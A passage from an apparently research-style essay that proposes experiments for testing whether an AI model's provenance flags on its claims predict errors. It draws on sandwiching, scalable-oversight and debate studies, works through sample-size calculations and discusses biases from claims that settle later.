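$E$ is 1 if the flags follow the grading perfectly and 0 if both copies flag the two types at the same rates. Suppose the first copy flags 70% of drug claims and 20% of dates, and the second flags 60% of drug claims and 30% of dates. The gap between the two types is 0.5 for the first copy and 0.3 for the second, so $E$ is half of 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.1. The grading made a small difference, but both copies mainly flag drug claims.

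The researchers must not use examples about dates or drugs to teach the copies to flag, or the flags would swap simply because the examples did. They could instead adapt the add-on that Shenoy and colleagues used to get models to describe their habits. They could assign the grading at random across many copies, train the add-on to report the grading in some copies, and test it on the rest.

The exchange could still give a misleading result, because checking dates may make a model more accurate about dates and so more confident. Its flags would then shift even if they reflected only how difficult each claim was for the model. Researchers should therefore compare claims with the same stated confidence, or use facts that both copies already know equally well.

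A score near 0 would count against flags that depend on the model's self-knowledge, but not against flags that use a record supplied by the developer. It would also mean little if the model were too small. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to make choices for 100 characters. The smaller models' accurate self-reports may have come from common sense. When the researchers generated the characters' preferences at random, only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of faithful self-report.

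*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that interpretability results on models with planted habits depend strongly on how researchers trained the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking that such a model has learned the habit, has kept its general abilities and still writes naturally. An exchange that appeared with only one training method would be weak evidence about commercial assistants.

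### Withholding grading where the answers are known

Neither experiment establishes that flagged claims are wrong more often. To test this, a developer could withhold good grading from part of a field that experts understand. It might randomly split drug classes into two halves, have pharmacists grade claims about one half, and score claims about the other half only for clarity. After training, the pharmacists would grade new claims about both halves. Training a second copy with the halves swapped would help rule out the possibility that one half was harder.

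The measure of the flags' usefulness is the difference in error rates between flagged and unflagged claims at the same stated confidence. If both groups are equally accurate when the assistant states 90% confidence, the flags add no information about accuracy beyond the stated confidence.

#### Sandwiching

The idea of keeping experts out until the end comes from sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a model that is more capable at a task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts then try to get the model to perform as well as it would if the experts supervised it. For example, people who barely know French might supervise a translation model, and fluent speakers would judge the result.

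Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Non-experts used a chatbot to answer specialised exam questions, and questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. With the chatbot, they scored 75.4% on the exam questions and 76.8% on the story questions. Without it, they scored 57.2% and 48.6%, and the chatbot alone scored at most 65.6% and 66.9%. Published estimates for experts were 90% and 93.5%.

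The experiment used existing answer keys instead of experts and did not retrain the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which would not be available to real supervisors of unchecked claims. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well unaided.

In the experiment with drug claims, as in sandwiching, the experts join late. Researchers use sandwiching to find ways to make non-experts' supervision good enough, whereas here the developer leaves the supervision weak and looks for the errors that result.

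#### A less optimistic second look

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from Bowman's experiment. On the exam questions, but not the story questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that some of the gain came from people answering when they already knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the chatbot. That strategy works less well as models come to know more of what people know.

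Recchia and colleagues also ran two new experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and found no overall advantage for the methods they tested. In the first, 192 people questioned a model that was right 75% of the time when asked directly, and the people were then right 71% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

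In the second, 106 freelancers read a model's answer to each question and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The half who also received research suggestions from the model got 73% right, compared with 74% for the other half and 73% for a group of ten people without any AI. Both main groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

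These results come from simple methods and two-choice questions, so they don't rule out better forms of supervision. But they suggest that, as a precaution, the pharmacists should research each claim before they learn which version the assistant gave, and should never see its flag or percentage.

Later studies also use known answers to measure how well weak supervision works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the judges' verdicts, mostly by making them accept fewer wrong answers. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors.

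Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used sandwiching for software planning. Their system asked users a series of easy questions and then wrote a requirements document. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document included 55% of the user's intended requirements, compared with 36% with ordinary conversation. However, the main comparison used simulated users and a model as the judge, so it is limited evidence about human non-experts.

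Such methods could improve a verification record if developers adopted them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier lab has been documented using them in production.

#### How many claims the experts must mark

Suppose unflagged claims are 90% accurate and flagged ones 80%, all at the same stated confidence. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number of claims needed in each group is

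$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, known as 80% power. With 90% and 80%, the formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.16)}{0.01} \approx 197$$

so the pharmacists would need to mark about 200 claims in each group. Smaller differences take many more:

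| Accuracy, unflagged | Accuracy, flagged | Claims per group |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 76% | 44 |
| 90% | 80% | 197 |
| 90% | 85% | 683 |
| 90% | 88% | 3,839 |

The researchers need a separate sample for each level of stated confidence they want to examine on its own. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but one misunderstanding can cause errors in several claims in the same answer. Taking only one claim from each answer avoids this problem.

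Failing to find a difference in accuracy isn't enough to dismiss flags. With 200 claims in each group and 85% accuracy in both, the uncertainty in the difference would be about seven percentage points either way. That result would rule out a ten-point gap but not a five-point one. Before the experiment, the developer should decide the smallest gap that would make flags worth having.

Experts' mistakes can also hide a gap. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims from AI research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing AI systems' verdicts and evidence.

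If experts misjudge true and false claims equally often, 90.9% accuracy would shrink a real ten-point gap to about eight points and raise the number of claims needed per group from 197 to about 390. At 60.8% accuracy, the gap would shrink to about two points, and each group would need more than 8,000 claims. Pharmacists checking a drug label should do much better than that, but the researchers should include some claims with known answers, without telling the pharmacists which ones, to make sure. Having experts review AI verdicts might help, though it could also bring back the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found.

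### Waiting for claims to settle

Some claims that can't be checked during training can be checked later. Researchers could record an assistant's forecasts and its judgements about open conjectures, along with any flags and stated probabilities, and wait for the answers. If flagged forecasts came true as often as unflagged ones with the same stated probability, the flags would have failed to identify weaker claims.

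The assistant must make the claims before the answers exist and must not have access to the answers later. Researchers should also keep the original version of the assistant's record, since graders may start checking a type of claim while the researchers wait for answers. In mathematics the wait may now be short, given how many open problems AI systems have settled in 2026.

Claims that later turn out to be right or wrong are not representative of claims that stay unverified. Forecasts need a definite outcome and a date, so researchers will tend to choose questions about elections, prices or sales. An explanation of why Prohibition failed has no future outcome or date to test it against. A model that accurately predicts next year's alcohol sales might still be poor at explaining events in the 1920s.

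Whether a claim is true can also affect how quickly it is settled. Suppose an assistant endorses 100 conjectures, of which 50 are true. One counterexample can refute a false conjecture, whereas a true one needs a full proof. If mathematicians refute 60% of the false ones and prove 20% of the true ones within five years, they will have settled 40, of which 10 are true. Judged on those 40, the assistant would appear to be right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

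Forecasts can have the opposite bias. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2027 but can't fail until the deadline. A study that ended in 2028 and counted only settled forecasts of this kind would find that all of them were right. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the forecasts in advance and counting them only after their deadlines. They can't do the same for conjectures, which have no deadline.

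Many forecasts also depend on the same event. If 200 forecasts all assume that one party will win an election, an unexpected result could make most of them wrong at once. The experiment therefore needs forecasts about many unrelated events, and the sample-size formula gives only a minimum.

### Scoring readers' decisions

A flag that predicts errors is useful only if it improves what people do. A randomised trial could test this by asking participants to prepare something like the school talk from an assistant's answer, with web access and limited time. They would use, correct or leave out each claim. One group would see no warning, another a blanket disclaimer and a third provenance flags. A fourth would see the same number of flags as the third, but placed at random, because earlier user experiments suggest that even uninformative hedges can make people more careful.

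The score should count the false claims people use, the true claims they drop and the time they spend checking. Flags would fail if they scored no better than the blanket disclaimer. If they scored better than the disclaimer but no better than the random flags, people would be responding to the reminder, not to the information about training.

The trial also has to count decisions about unflagged claims. Suppose an assistant makes 100 false claims, and readers without flags use 60 of them. With flags, readers use only 40% of the flagged false claims but 80% of the unflagged ones. If 72 of the false claims carry flags, readers use about 51 in total. If only 50 carry flags, readers use 60, the same number as without flags. A trial that scored only flagged claims would show the same drop in use, from 60% to 40%, in both cases.

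Unflagged errors are rare in a realistic answer, so the trial needs many participants. If 28 of the 1,000 claims are both false and unflagged, a participant who sees ten claims will meet an average of 0.28 such errors. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in how often participants use these false claims takes 79 decisions, and so about 280 participants, per group. Adding more false claims would reduce the number of participants needed, but might also make them more suspicious than they would be of a real assistant.

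*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) offers some useful methods. The researchers asked 507 people about little-known scientific developments before and after they read AI arguments. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two models, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after one model argued for an assigned answer. Guessing would give 50%, and many people were still wrong after the debate.

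Carro and colleagues recorded each person's initial answer, which let them separate what people learned from what they already believed. A trial of flags could do the same. It should also log searches instead of asking people whether they checked. It should record whether each search corrected the error, since searching can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

The trial would need to last several weeks to show whether people keep checking flagged claims after several turn out to be true. If an improvement on the first day disappeared by the fourth week, that would be a reason not to adopt flags.

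### Claims that nobody can settle

Some questions are too hard for any one expert but still have a correct answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates accuracy on such questions partly from labels that only rule out a wrong option. For example, if each question has four options and experts rule out one wrong option at random, an incorrect answer will match the ruled-out option a third of the time. An assistant that chose the ruled-out option on 10% of questions would therefore have an error rate of about 30%. The method can extend the experiments to questions that need several kinds of expertise, but only if one option is right.

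Breaking a claim into parts also has limits. Historians could settle many factual questions about Prohibition and still disagree about how much each finding matters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that when hard research tasks are broken down, some of the smaller questions are still matters of judgement on which experts disagree.

Researchers can test whether the assistant flags its explanation of Prohibition as the record requires, whether that flag would change if the grading changed, and whether readers present the explanation as one view among several. None of the five experiments can show whether flagged explanations of this kind are wrong more often than unflagged claims with the same stated confidence, because nobody will ever know which of these explanations are correct.
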